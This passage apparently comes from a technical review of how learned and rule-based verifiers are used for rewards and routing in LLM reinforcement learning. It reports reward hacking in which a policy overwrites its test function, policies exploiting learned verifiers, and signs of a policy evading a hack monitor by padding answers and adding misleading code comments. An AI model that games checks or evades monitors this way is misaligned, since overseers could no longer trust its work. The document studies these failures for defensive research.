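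Gupta and Joshi cite error rates for both kinds of check on MATH-500. A rule-based check rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones. The first three rows of the table apply these rates to 1,000 answers, 100 of them correct, assuming the two checks err independently. The last three rows replace the rule-based check with hypothetical weak tests that accept every correct answer and 20 per cent of wrong ones.

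| R | Reward given when | Correct answers rewarded (of 100) | Wrong answers rewarded (of 900) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rules | R accepts | 90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Precise rules | Both accept | 75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Precise rules | Either accepts | 98 | 302 | 0.65 |
| Weak tests | R accepts | 100 | 180 | 0.80 |
| Weak tests | Both accept | 84 | 60 | 0.77 |
| Weak tests | Either accepts | 100 | 422 | 0.53 |

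With the precise rules, the gate has no false acceptances to remove, so all it does is reject another 15 correct answers. With the weak tests, it removes two-thirds of the false acceptances, and the share of rewarded answers that are wrong falls from 64 to 42 per cent. J still falls slightly. If errors are independent, the gate raises J only when

a_R (1 − a_V) > (1 − b_R) b_V

where a is a check's false acceptance rate and b its false rejection rate. For the weak tests, V would have to reject fewer than about 13 per cent of correct answers.

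Developers get conflicting advice about this trade-off. As Gupta and Joshi note, Plesner and colleagues recommend putting precision first, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximising J. The better choice could depend on the type of error. The theory behind J assumes random errors, so accepting a slightly lower J is reasonable if the gate removes false acceptances that the policy could learn to exploit.

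The gate also reduces the training signal. If the policy answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time and samples eight rollouts per group, the precise rules alone reward no rollouts in 47 per cent of groups. Requiring answers to pass both checks raises this to 54 per cent. Accepting answers that pass either check lowers it to 2 per cent, but then about three-quarters of the rewarded answers are wrong.

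A gate that can only remove reward can still cause a policy update where there would otherwise be none. If R accepts all eight rollouts for a question, every advantage is zero. If V then vetoes one of them, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven +0.38, even if all eight are correct. On questions the policy has mastered, training therefore discourages only the answers that the learned verifier wrongly rejects.

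### Rescuing answers that the rules reject

In mathematics, rule-based checks mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so developers often use a learned verifier to accept answers the rules rejected instead of vetoing answers they accepted. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined about 226,000 answers that Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 per cent of them were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The most common cause of false rejection was ordinary language, as when the reference was "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every rollout for half of the questions, while the two language models did so for only 35 per cent, so false rejections had removed the training signal from about 15 per cent of questions.

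TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 159,000 examples to recognise such cases. For each rollout, the reward works as follows:

1. Prime Verifier compares the final answer with the reference. If it accepts, the reward is 1.
2. If it rejects, TinyV reads the question, the reference and the final answer, and replies "True" or "False".
3. "True" earns a reward of 1 and "False" earns 0.

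This is the either-accept rule, which Huang and colleagues' hybrid also used, so each false acceptance by TinyV earns the full reward.

Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with GRPO. With TinyV, training took only 6 per cent longer, and the average score on four benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Most of this gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the researchers built from questions whose answers are hard to check with rules. Qwen2.5-7B gained 10 points there and only 0.2 points on average across the other three. The training questions also favoured TinyV, because the researchers picked ones on which Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected correct answers.

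The results do not show that the rescue is safe. Gupta and Joshi point out that the published results omit TinyV's false acceptance rate. The training runs also lasted only about 470 steps, and in Huang and colleagues' hybrid, one policy took nearly that long to exploit the fine-tuned verifier.

### Ranking answers within the rule's verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keep the rule's verdict in charge and let a learned score make finer distinctions below it. Their method, HERO, first splits the rollouts for a question into those that the rules accept and those that they reject. Within each set, it rescales the learned scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If u is an answer's rescaled score, its reward is

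−α + 2αu if the rules reject it

1 − β + 2βu if the rules accept it

With α and β both at 0.05, rejected answers receive rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A rejected answer therefore can't outrank an accepted one, however much the reward model overrates the rejected answer, whereas a plain weighted sum of the two signals doesn't guarantee this.

The experiments used AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 questions at a time. On tests whose answers rules can't check reliably, GPT-4o compared each answer with the known one.

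| Training questions | Test questions | Reward model alone | Rules alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |

A weighted sum scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easily checked tests, depending on the weights, so at best it roughly matched the rules alone. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference. HERO also beat both baselines on a second, weaker model.

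The formula's distinctions among rejected answers, which a strictly conservative gate would never make, helped more than its distinctions among accepted answers. On the easily checked tests, the policy scored 59.4 without any learned distinctions, 60.3 with distinctions among accepted answers alone, and 61.4 with distinctions among rejected answers alone. On HardVerify-Math the corresponding scores were 62.2, 65.2 and 68.4. Tao and colleagues attribute the larger gain from rejected answers to the richer feedback that the policy gets about different kinds of mistakes.

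The learned score has the most influence when the rules reject a whole group, because it alone then separates the answers. GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies even the small differences that the narrow range allows, so the range limits this influence only if training skips that division. HERO's training may have skipped it. HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a question by a weight that is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The division would cancel this weight, yet Tao and colleagues report that the weight raised HERO's score from 60.8 to 62.0.

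Without the rules, training collapsed when the reward model supplied the only reward on questions that are hard to check. The average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75 per cent at step 50 to below 20 per cent at step 100, and then to almost zero. The same reward model trained the policy without a collapse on questions that are easy to check. The table's scores for the reward model alone are far above zero even on the hard-to-check questions, so they probably come from checkpoints before any collapse and understate how much stability the rules added.

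A stricter threshold would not have made this reward model a substitute for the rules. On 750 answers to hard-to-check questions, the better of the rule-based checkers accepted 68.4 per cent of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. With a threshold of 1, the reward model accepted 91.7 per cent of the correct answers but also 46.4 per cent of the wrong ones. With a threshold of 7, it accepted 62.4 per cent of the correct answers, fewer than the rules did, and still accepted 18.1 per cent of the wrong ones.

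### Step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO unless the rules reject every rollout for a question, and only then scores the steps with a process reward model.

Each step's credit is then the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. For a solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the credits are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.2. To calculate each step's advantage, the method subtracts the average credit over all steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation. The paper proves that raising or rescaling all the credits for a question by the same amount leaves these advantages unchanged, so a trick that helps every rollout equally does not increase any step's advantage. But a new exploit usually appears in one or two rollouts first, and the proof does not cover that case. Summing the scores also favours long solutions. The first of ten steps that each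 score 0.5 gets a credit of 5.0, compared with 2.7 for the first of three steps that each score 0.9.

The experiments compared the gated method with simpler uses of the same process reward model. The policy in the table is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on MATH problems.

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
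| Product of step scores, only when all answers fail | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| Credit for each step, always | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| Credit for each step, only when all answers fail | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

Using the product of the step scores as the reward led to collapse, and adding the gate was enough to prevent it. The more elaborate credit for each step added comparatively little. A 7-billion-parameter policy did not collapse, scoring 92.0 on GSM8K with the product alone and 92.3 with the rules.

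The gains over the rules are modest. The average over six benchmarks rose by 3.0 points for the small policy and 1.6 for the large one. The paper reports average improvements of about 20 and 12 per cent, but these are averages of relative gains, and small test sets dominate them. For example, the larger policy's 50 per cent gain on AIME 2024 came from solving three problems out of 30 instead of two.

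The gate also opened often. Before training, the small policy failed every attempt on 45.6 per cent of MATH problems and 82.9 per cent of a harder set, DAPO-MATH, so most updates on the harder set would come from the learned score. Yet the process reward model's scores matched correctness poorly on DAPO-MATH, though they matched it reasonably well on MATH-500.

Another experiment trained the policy only on 2,969 problems that it had always failed. The product of step scores did not cause a collapse in this setting, and the resulting policy scored 64.5 on GSM8K, compared with 49.4 with the rules alone and 68.0 with *VeriGate*. Neither learned signal helped much on the failed problems, where fewer than 2 per cent of answers were correct with either. However, the gated policy scored much higher on a second process reward model that was not used in training (0.142 compared with 0.033), so its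 reasoning was probably less tailored to the first model's biases.

None of these three designs is strictly conservative. The next table shows how each treats a wrong answer that the rules reject but the learned verifier scores too highly.

| Design | Rules accept another answer in the group | Rules reject the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Both must accept | No reward | No reward |
| TinyV | Full reward | Full reward |
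| HERO | Ranks below every accepted answer | Can rank first |
| VeriGate | No reward | Can be reinforced |

### Penalising flagged answers or dropping them

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of methods for preventing reward hacking, tests the veto more strictly. The policy, Qwen3-4B, solved LeetCode problems, and a function, run_tests(), checked its code. A planted loophole let the policy replace that function with its own version. Before training, the policy hacked or tried to hack 0.09 per cent of the time. Without a safeguard, the policy learned to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run, and the trained policies hacked 79 per cent of the time.

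The experiments added a monitor that flags suspected hacks and compared two ways of handling flagged rollouts. Screening drops them from the update. The penalty subtracts as much as a correct solution earns, so a flagged hack gets zero net reward, as it would under a gate that requires both checks to accept.

Suppose a group of eight answers contains one correct answer, five ordinary failures and two flagged hacks. With the penalty, the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training pushes the policy away from the hacks. Screening removes the two hacks before advantages are computed for the remaining six answers, so training neither reinforces nor discourages the hacks.

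With a perfect monitor, hacking stayed near zero with the penalty and reached only 0.9 per cent with screening. Policies trained with either method solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The small rise under screening probably came from answers that solved the problem but also replaced the test function. The monitor did not count these as hacks, so training continued to reinforce that behaviour.

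Imperfect monitors separated the two methods more clearly. Each combination had three runs:

- A monitor that read the policy's internal activations was about 80 per cent accurate. None of the penalty runs learned to hack, but one screening run did.
- A language model judge was only about 50 per cent accurate during training but caught 85 to 95 per cent of hacks. The penalty still gave protection, while two of the three screening runs learned to hack.
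- A perfect monitor with 10 per cent of its verdicts flipped allowed one penalty run to learn to hack.

Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20 per cent in four screening runs and one penalty run. The penalty reduced coding performance slightly more than screening did, by about 2.3 points at equal monitor accuracy, because it lowers the reward for answers that the monitor wrongly flags as hacks.

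A penalty can be too small to deter hacking. Suppose the monitor flags 90 per cent of hacks and 10 per cent of other answers, and the penalty is c. A hack then receives an average reward of 1 − 0.9c and an honest failure receives −0.1c, so hacking is worse than failing only if c exceeds 1.25. In general, the penalty has to exceed 1/J, where J is the monitor's signal factor (0.8 here). The benchmark used a penalty of 1, so with the flipped monitor, hacking received a higher average reward than honest work on any question that the policy solved less than 20 per cent of the time.

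The same calculation shows a limit of the both-accept gate. If V misses 10 per cent of hacks, a hack earns 0.1 on average, while an honest failure earns 0. Withholding reward can make a hack worth less than a correct answer but never less than an honest failure, so the policy still has a reason to hack on questions it almost never solves.

Screening failed differently in one run, where the monitor eventually flagged more than half of all rollouts and left few answers in each update. The hacks it missed therefore had a large effect, and the policy learned to hack even though most of its attempts to do so were screened out.

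### A gate is still a target

Rewarding an answer only when both R and V accept it guarantees that V adds no false acceptances to any fixed set of answers. But training changes which answers the policy produces, and the policy can learn to satisfy both R and V.

Some runs in the benchmark showed signs that the policy was learning to evade the monitor. In the runs where the policy learned to hack, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten steps and the last ten, while in the other runs it dropped only slightly or rose. In one run with the language model judge, the policy's answers became much longer, which made the judge less accurate. In another run, with the monitor that read activations, the policy added unnecessary and misleading comments to its code. There were too few such runs to establish that the policy had learned evasion.

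Any exploit that passes both checks would also have passed R alone, so the gate lets through no new exploits. But it can change which answers earn the most reward. With the weak tests in the first table, a correct answer earns 1.00 on average without the gate and 0.84 with it. An exploit that always passes both checks earns 1.00 either way, so the gate gives it an advantage over correct answers that it did not have before.

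### Requiring several verifiers to agree

A developer can make V stricter by combining several learned verifiers. One option is to use their lowest score. Another is to take their average score and subtract a measure of their disagreement, such as one standard deviation, so that an answer needs both a high average and broad agreement. The table shows both rules with made-up scores from three verifiers.

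| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Wrong, overrated by one verifier | 0.99, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Wrong, overrated by all three | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Both rules catch an error that only one verifier makes, but they miss an error that all the verifiers share, because then the verifiers agree and the lowest score is high. Training against the ensemble makes this problem worse over time. Answers that fool only one verifier get little reward, so the exploits that still get a high reward are those that fool every verifier.

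Shared errors are common. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading language model judges were so strongly correlated that the panel was worth only about two independent votes. If errors were independent and occurred at the rates given earlier for the language model verifier, nine judges would all accept only about one wrong answer in 18,000, while two would both accept 11 per cent of wrong answers. Even with independent errors, requiring all nine judges to accept an answer would reject about 80 per cent of correct answers.

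Better ways of combining the votes may help a little. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a method that accounts for correlated errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralised two of the stock phrases that fool judges. In another, combining the votes differently recovered at most 11 per cent of the gain expected from independent judges. Neither study involved training a policy against the combined verdict.

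### Hard filters and soft weights

A threshold gives no credit to an answer that scores just below it. If the verifier is noisy, it may be better to use its verdict to weight answers than to accept or reject them. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in a setting without reference answers. The policy samples 64 answers to a question, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the rollouts that match it. When the most common answer is wrong, training makes it even more common.

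Their remedy is a small language model that turns each solution into a Python program, runs it, and checks whether the output matches the solution's answer. An answer that passes counts as ω votes, and any other answer counts as one. When ω is 1, this is a plain majority vote. As ω grows without limit, the vote becomes a hard filter that discards every answer that failed the check.

Suppose 30 rollouts give a wrong answer and 20 give the right one, and the check passes 3 of the wrong rollouts and 10 of the right ones. With ω = 5, each passing rollout counts as five votes and each of the others as one. The right answer then wins by 60 votes to 42, so the check corrects the label that a simple majority would have given. Now suppose 40 rollouts give the right answer but none pass, while 2 of 5 rollouts with the same wrong answer do. The right answer still wins by 40 votes to 13, but a hard filter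 would choose the wrong answer because it counts only the two rollouts that passed.

Soft weights beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. Hard filtering gave worse results. Only 25 to 39 per cent of the answers the verifier passed were correct. For the model with the lowest figure, the published accuracy and recall imply that about 13 per cent of all answers were correct, so a pass roughly doubled the chance that an answer was right. About 9 per cent of the answers it rejected were correct. The verifier was therefore informative, with a Youden's J of about 0.28, but it missed nearly half of the correct answers, and a hard filter discards all of those.

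These verdicts were used to weight votes for a label, not to gate a rule-based reward, so the result may not apply directly to gating. Still, it suggests that a verifier that rejects many correct answers is poorly suited to use as a veto. A soft weight, however, lets some false acceptances count, and Liao and colleagues found that a very weak verifier made the labels less stable than plain voting did.

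### Tasks without a trustworthy first check

A conservative gate works only as well as the check that grants the reward. When trained on questions that rules can check easily, HERO beat the reward model alone by 5.6 points on easily checked tests and 11.7 points on the others. When the training questions were hard to check, the rules rarely accepted any answer, and the gains shrank to 1.7 and 2.8 points.

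Developers can sometimes build an exact check where no reference answer exists. On logic puzzles, Liao and colleagues replaced the Python program with a logic solver. Accuracy rose from 52.1 to 78.5 per cent, whereas training on the majority answer alone lowered it to 48.6. Gupta and Joshi describe a method for mathematics that uses the majority answer as the label only if a formal proof confirms it. One policy trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it reached when trained on the true answers.

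Medical advice, legal analysis and creative writing have no comparable solver or proof checker. If R is another learned judge, the both-accept rule becomes an ensemble of two learned judges, and an answer that both wrongly accept still receives the full reward.

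## Using the score to accept, reject or escalate

A policy that doesn't train on a verifier's score can't learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes. A system can instead use the score to choose which answers to accept, reject or send to a stronger check, such as a person, a test suite or a larger model.

### Two thresholds

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out the best rule when a cheap verifier scores every answer between 0 and 1 and a strong check, which they treat as always right, is available at a price. The rule should minimise

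share of answers checked + λ₁ × share of wrong answers accepted + λ₂ × share of correct answers rejected

where the last two terms count only decisions made without the strong check. The developer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂ according to how serious each kind of error is.

Suppose half of the answers are correct and the weights are 5 for accepting wrong answers and 2 for rejecting correct ones. Each weight applies to only half of the answers, so accepting one wrong answer is as bad as running 5/0.5 = 10 strong checks, and rejecting one correct answer is as bad as running 2/0.5 = 4. If the score is calibrated, an answer with score w is wrong with probability 1 − w. The expected loss, measured in strong checks, is therefore 10(1 − w) for accepting the answer, 4w for rejecting it and 1 for checking it.

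| Score | Cost of accepting | Cost of rejecting | Cost of checking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 1 | Reject |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 1 | Reject or check |
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1 | Check |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 1 | Accept or check |
| 0.97 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1 | Accept |

The best rule is to reject answers that score below 0.25, accept those above 0.9 and send the rest to the strong check. In general, the lower threshold is (share of correct answers)/λ₂ and the upper one is 1 − (share of wrong answers)/λ₁. If avoiding errors matters little compared with avoiding checks, the lower threshold is above the upper one. No answers then go to the strong check, and a single cut-off between rejecting and accepting is best.

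Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. A verifier that gives every answer 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when half of the answers are correct, but the rule would send every answer to the strong check. Kiyani and colleagues call the missing property sharpness, which means that scores are often close to 0 or 1. The next table applies the same weights to three calibrated verifiers.

| Scores the verifier gives | Share of answers checked | Average cost per answer |
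|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 for half, 0.8 for half | 50% | 0.90 |
| 0.05 for half, 0.95 for half | 0% | 0.35 |

The second verifier halves the number of checks but cuts the total cost by only a tenth, because one in five of the answers it rejects is correct.

### Adjusting the thresholds during use

Real scores are rarely calibrated this well, and developers often don't know the share of correct answers in advance. Kiyani and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm, selective strong verification, that finds the thresholds as answers arrive. The developer sets a target α for the share of wrong answers accepted and a target β for the share of correct answers rejected. For each answer, the algorithm works as follows:

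1. The cheap verifier scores the answer.
2. If the score lies between the two thresholds, the strong check decides.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system usually accepts the answer, but with a small probability it runs the strong check instead. Below the lower threshold, it usually rejects the answer, with the same kind of exception.
4. If a strong check finds that the answer is wrong, the upper threshold moves. It rises by η(1 − α)/q if the answer scored above it and falls by ηα/q otherwise. Here η is a step size, and q is the probability that an answer in that region gets a strong check.
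5. If a strong check finds that the answer is correct, the lower threshold moves. It falls by η(1 − β)/q if the answer scored below it and rises by ηβ/q otherwise.

The algorithm also stops the two thresholds from crossing.

The random checks in step 3 are the only way to find out whether the system was right to accept or reject an answer on the score alone. If the verifier began to overrate nearly all answers, the system would accept nearly all of them, and without these checks the mistakes would go unnoticed.

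Dividing by q makes up for the errors that the random checks miss. Suppose α is 0.05, η is 0.01, and one in ten high-scoring answers gets a strong check, so q is 0.1. Each wrong answer found above the upper threshold raises that threshold by 0.095. The checks find only one in ten of these, so the average rise per wrong answer above the threshold is 0.0095. A wrong answer in the middle region always gets a check and lowers the threshold by 0.0005, so 19 of them offset one above the threshold. The threshold therefore settles where about one in 20 wrong answers scores above it, which is the target.

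The algorithm is proven to keep both error rates close to their targets over long runs, whatever questions arrive and however inaccurate the verifier's scores are, but the guarantee is loose for short runs. With a step size of 0.05 and random checks on a tenth of the confident cases, the proven bound at 95 per cent confidence allows the share of wrong answers that it accepts to exceed the target by 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers, and by 3 points after 100,000.

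In the experiments, the error rates stayed much closer to the targets. Kiyani and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer problems from the MATH benchmark. They used a DeepSeek chat model as the weak verifier, and GPT-4o did the strong check by comparing answers with the known results. With both targets at 5 per cent, the final error rates were between 4.3 and 5.3 per cent at all three difficulty levels tested. However, the step sizes and starting thresholds differed between settings, so a developer might need to tune them to do as well.

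They also tested the algorithm on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. The weak verifier scored each move, and the strong check was a program with access to the solution.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Every move checked | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Cheap verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

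With a 1 per cent target, the system used 46 per cent fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest MATH problems. There, the system reached 60 per cent accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, while running a strong check on every answer gave 63.5 per cent with 2.8.

Kiyani and colleagues attribute the difference to sharpness, the average distance of the score from 0.5. It was 0.467 on easy problems and 0.358 on hard ones, out of a maximum of 0.5. But a sharp score can still be badly calibrated. On the easy problems, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (the Brier score) was 0.089. Since 92.2 per cent of those answers were correct, scoring every answer 0.922 would have given a better Brier score of 0.072. The fixed two-threshold rule would have been unreliable with these scores, whereas the online algorithm doesn't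 need calibration.

### Limiting errors among the answers released

If the model is rarely right, a system that accepts only 5 per cent of wrong answers can still release many of them. Similarly, rewards on hard questions can go mostly to wrong answers.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) instead limits the share of released answers that are wrong. Its example is a hospital that runs its own clinical model, updates it weekly, and has a contract under which at most 5 per cent of released answers may fail a rule-based check. The limit applies at every moment, so a failure rate above 5 per cent in the first month would breach the contract even if the yearly average were lower.

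The method tries 15 possible thresholds at once and keeps a running total for each, starting at 1. Whenever an answer would pass a threshold, the method multiplies that threshold's total by

1 + λα if the answer is correct

1 − λ(1 − α) if the answer is wrong

where α is now the permitted share of wrong answers among those released, and λ is a bet that the method sets from earlier results. If a threshold lets through too many errors, its total has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 600, for example, is at most 1 in 600. A total that high is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe. The system uses the loosest threshold that has passed this test and releases nothing until one has.

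With α at 0.2 and a fixed bet of 0.625, each correct answer multiplies the total by 1.125 and each wrong one halves it. Reaching 600 would take 55 correct answers in a row, and each mistake would cancel out about six correct answers.

With high probability, the resulting bound holds simultaneously at all times. It allows the share of errors to exceed α by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers. The guarantee for selective strong verification applies only at a single time chosen in advance.

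Khosravi and Huo tested the method on 480 replayed streams of questions from medicine, finance, law and other fields. The share of errors among released answers never exceeded the limit. On a set of medical exam questions, for example, the model was wrong 31.5 per cent of the time and the limit was 20 per cent. The system released 39.4 per cent of the answers, and 11.4 per cent of those were wrong. The limit also held in 100 streams built from live runs in which the model was updated between rounds.

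In 16 settings where the order of the questions made conditions change sharply, the method again never broke the limit, but it released nothing in 9 of them. That doesn't fit the paper's summary, which describes the method as both staying safe and acting in every setting.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The model and the score may change only between rounds, before the system sees the next result.
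- Loosening the threshold must never lower the error rate among the answers that pass.
- A threshold that was safe must stay safe, or change only within known limits. The basic version never withdraws its approval of a threshold. Another version starts again at fixed intervals, but needs about 100 to 400 rounds to approve a threshold each time.
- The final check must be deterministic and, in the basic version, must run on every answer, including those the system withholds.

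The last assumption excludes language model judges. It also limits the method's practical value, because an operator who can run the check before release can block the failures directly. The method is more useful when the result arrives later or when the operator can check only a random sample. Khosravi and Huo allow for random sampling in a variant that takes longer to approve a threshold. Their experiments used agreement among several sampled answers as the score, so the evidence for using the method with a learned verifier is indirect.

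### Routing between models

A system can also send a doubtful case to a larger model instead of a strong check. In *R2V Agent*, a small language model works through a task step by step, and a router can hand any step to a much larger model. The router is a small neural network that estimates the probability that the small model will fail the task if it continues alone. Its 15 inputs include the spread of the verifier's scores over five candidate actions and the small model's uncertainty about its next words.

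If a step costs 1 with the small model and 50 with the large one, and a failure costs 100, the best rule is to escalate when the estimated probability of failure is at least (50 − 1)/100 = 0.49. The rule has only one threshold because one of the two models has to act.

The small model first learned from larger models' attempts and from pairs of actions ranked with the verifier's help. It then stayed fixed while the router learned. The verifiers were hand-written scoring rules. For command-line tasks, for example, the rules searched the terminal output for phrases such as "all tests passed". The table shows how well each verifier's average score separated successful from failed attempts, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The success rates are averages over four small models.

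| Task | Verifier's AUC | Small model alone | With router | Steps sent to large model | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | 0.856 | 91.9% | 94.3% | 0.6% | 98.8% |
| Household tasks in text | about 0.78 | 64.6% | 98.2% | 41.7% | 98.7% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.508 | 81.1% | 93.3% | 33.9% | 98.1% |

The command-line verifier's accuracy was close to chance, yet routing on those tasks raised success by 12 points. The router had other inputs, and the verifier's scores may help at particular steps even if their average is a poor guide to the whole attempt. With one small model, removing the scores lowered success on the command-line tasks from 95.7 to 90.6 per cent but made no difference in programming, where the verifier was most accurate. The router was not retrained without the scores, so the experiment may overstate how much it needed them. The command-line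 test set also had only about 14 tasks.

*ORACLE* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) studied a router that keeps learning during use. For each task, the router chose between a 9-billion-parameter model and a 27-billion-parameter model, and it learned from a verifier's verdict on the finished work. In one setting, a single verifier designed for software patches judged every task. It marked every customer service and command-line task as failed, because those tasks don't produce patches. In the other setting, the system picked a verifier for each request by comparing the request with five examples of each task type, and it picked the right one 97 to 99 per cent of the time.

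| Task | Gain over random choice, patch verifier only | Gain over random choice, matching verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Software repair | 17.9 points | 17.9 points |
| Customer service | −0.2 points | 8.9 points |
| Command-line tasks | 0.1 points | 9.9 points |

A verifier that rejects everything has a J of zero, so the router had nothing to learn from on two of the three task types. The matching verifiers were the benchmarks' own checkers, so the experiment shows the harm from using an unsuitable verifier but not how well a router would learn from a noisy one.

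These gains are for a router that ignores cost, and they may come mostly from the router learning that the larger model is better. The smaller model solved 44 per cent of tasks overall and the larger one 70 per cent, so always choosing the larger one would beat a random choice by about 13 points. When Raj and colleagues took cost into account, matching the verifier to the task still raised accuracy by about 7 points over the single verifier at the same cost.

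### Does routing beat a fixed choice?

Comparing a router only with a system that always calls every verifier can overstate how much money the router's decisions save. If one verifier is as good as the full set, always using that one saves just as much. *ROUTEAUDIT* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares routers with every fixed choice of verifiers, including none.

The experiment used 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, each with one answer from a small model and one from a 4-billion-parameter model. The router could call up to three verifiers before the system chose between the two answers. One verifier prompted the small model to judge whether its own answer was correct, and another did the same with the larger model. The third prompted the larger model to compare and judge the two answers.

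Always using only the third verifier matched the accuracy of the full set with a half to two-thirds fewer calls. When Hu and colleagues chose the single verifier using a separate set of problems, it matched the full set in three of four settings. They then trained 480 routers of six types, and none did better than the best fixed choice at the main price for verifier calls. Across 68 combinations of setting and price, the selected router never had a statistically established advantage.

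Some of their earlier routers scored between 3.8 and 17.1 points below a fixed pair of verifiers, mainly because they accepted the small model's answer too readily after that model's own check had passed it.

The verifiers made many of the same mistakes. The small model's self-check errors correlated with those of the other two verifiers at 0.57 to 0.88, so calling another verifier added little information. Accuracy also had little room to improve, because always taking the larger model's answer would have scored 89.3 per cent and using all the verifiers scored at most 89.8.

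The study doesn't rule out a useful router. The test would have detected a true gain of 3 points only 44 per cent of the time, and a gain of 1 point only 3 per cent of the time. After subtracting the cost of calls, perfect routing might still have improved the outcome by up to 3.4 to 4.5 points, depending on the setting. Verifiers with less similar errors, such as a program that runs code, might increase the potential gain from routing, but Hu and colleagues did not test any.

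*CoBa* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result on harder problems, mostly competition mathematics. Its system samples a few solutions and scores them all with an 8-billion-parameter model. It stops sampling if the solutions mostly agree and the score is high. Otherwise it samples up to eight, and a 14-billion-parameter model examines the four most promising. Its average accuracy was 85.13 per cent, compared with 85.12 per cent for a majority vote over 16 solutions, and it used 59 per cent less computation.

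A vote over eight solutions is a tougher comparison. It reached 84.53 per cent, too close to the routed system's score to establish a difference statistically, and the routed system used only 18 per cent less computation. The rules for stopping and escalating were set by hand. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network to make these decisions instead, it did little more than take the first answer.

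### What a routing error costs

If a router escalates a case unnecessarily, the system runs one extra check or makes one extra call to a larger model. If it fails to escalate, one bad answer gets through or one task fails. Neither mistake changes the policy. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers from a frozen policy is wrong and overrated by the verifier. After a million similar questions, the system has released about 1,000 such errors, and the rate is still one in 1,000. If the policy is instead trained on the verifier's scores, the same error can spread to most of its answers, as the openers and empty responses did in the collapsed policies.

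The harm from a bad estimate is also easier to bound when the score is used for routing than when it is used as a reward. *R2V Agent* proves that errors in the router's probabilities raise the average cost per decision by at most the average error times the cost of a failure. If the probabilities are off by 0.1 on average and a failure costs 100, the increase is at most 10. No similar bound covers a reward error, because its effect depends on what the policy learns from it.

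A bound on the average error can still hide serious harm. One wrong dose in a clinical answer may matter more than thousands of unnecessary checks. If the verifier always scores answers with a particular kind of mistake too highly, the same kind of patient will receive that mistake every time.

The router that Raj and colleagues studied falls between the two cases. A wrong verdict affects its later decisions, but at worst it learns to pick the weaker of two existing models. Correcting the feedback can repair the router without retraining either model.

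### When the guarantees lapse

The fixed thresholds depend on calibration, which holds only for a particular model and mix of questions. Suppose a score is calibrated when half of the answers are correct, and the system then moves to questions that the model gets right only 10 per cent of the time. If the verifier scores correct and wrong answers as it did before, an answer scored 0.95 is now right only 68 per cent of the time. If a wrong acceptance is still as bad as running 10 checks, accepting that answer is on average as bad as running 3.2 checks and saves only one, but the old thresholds still accept it.

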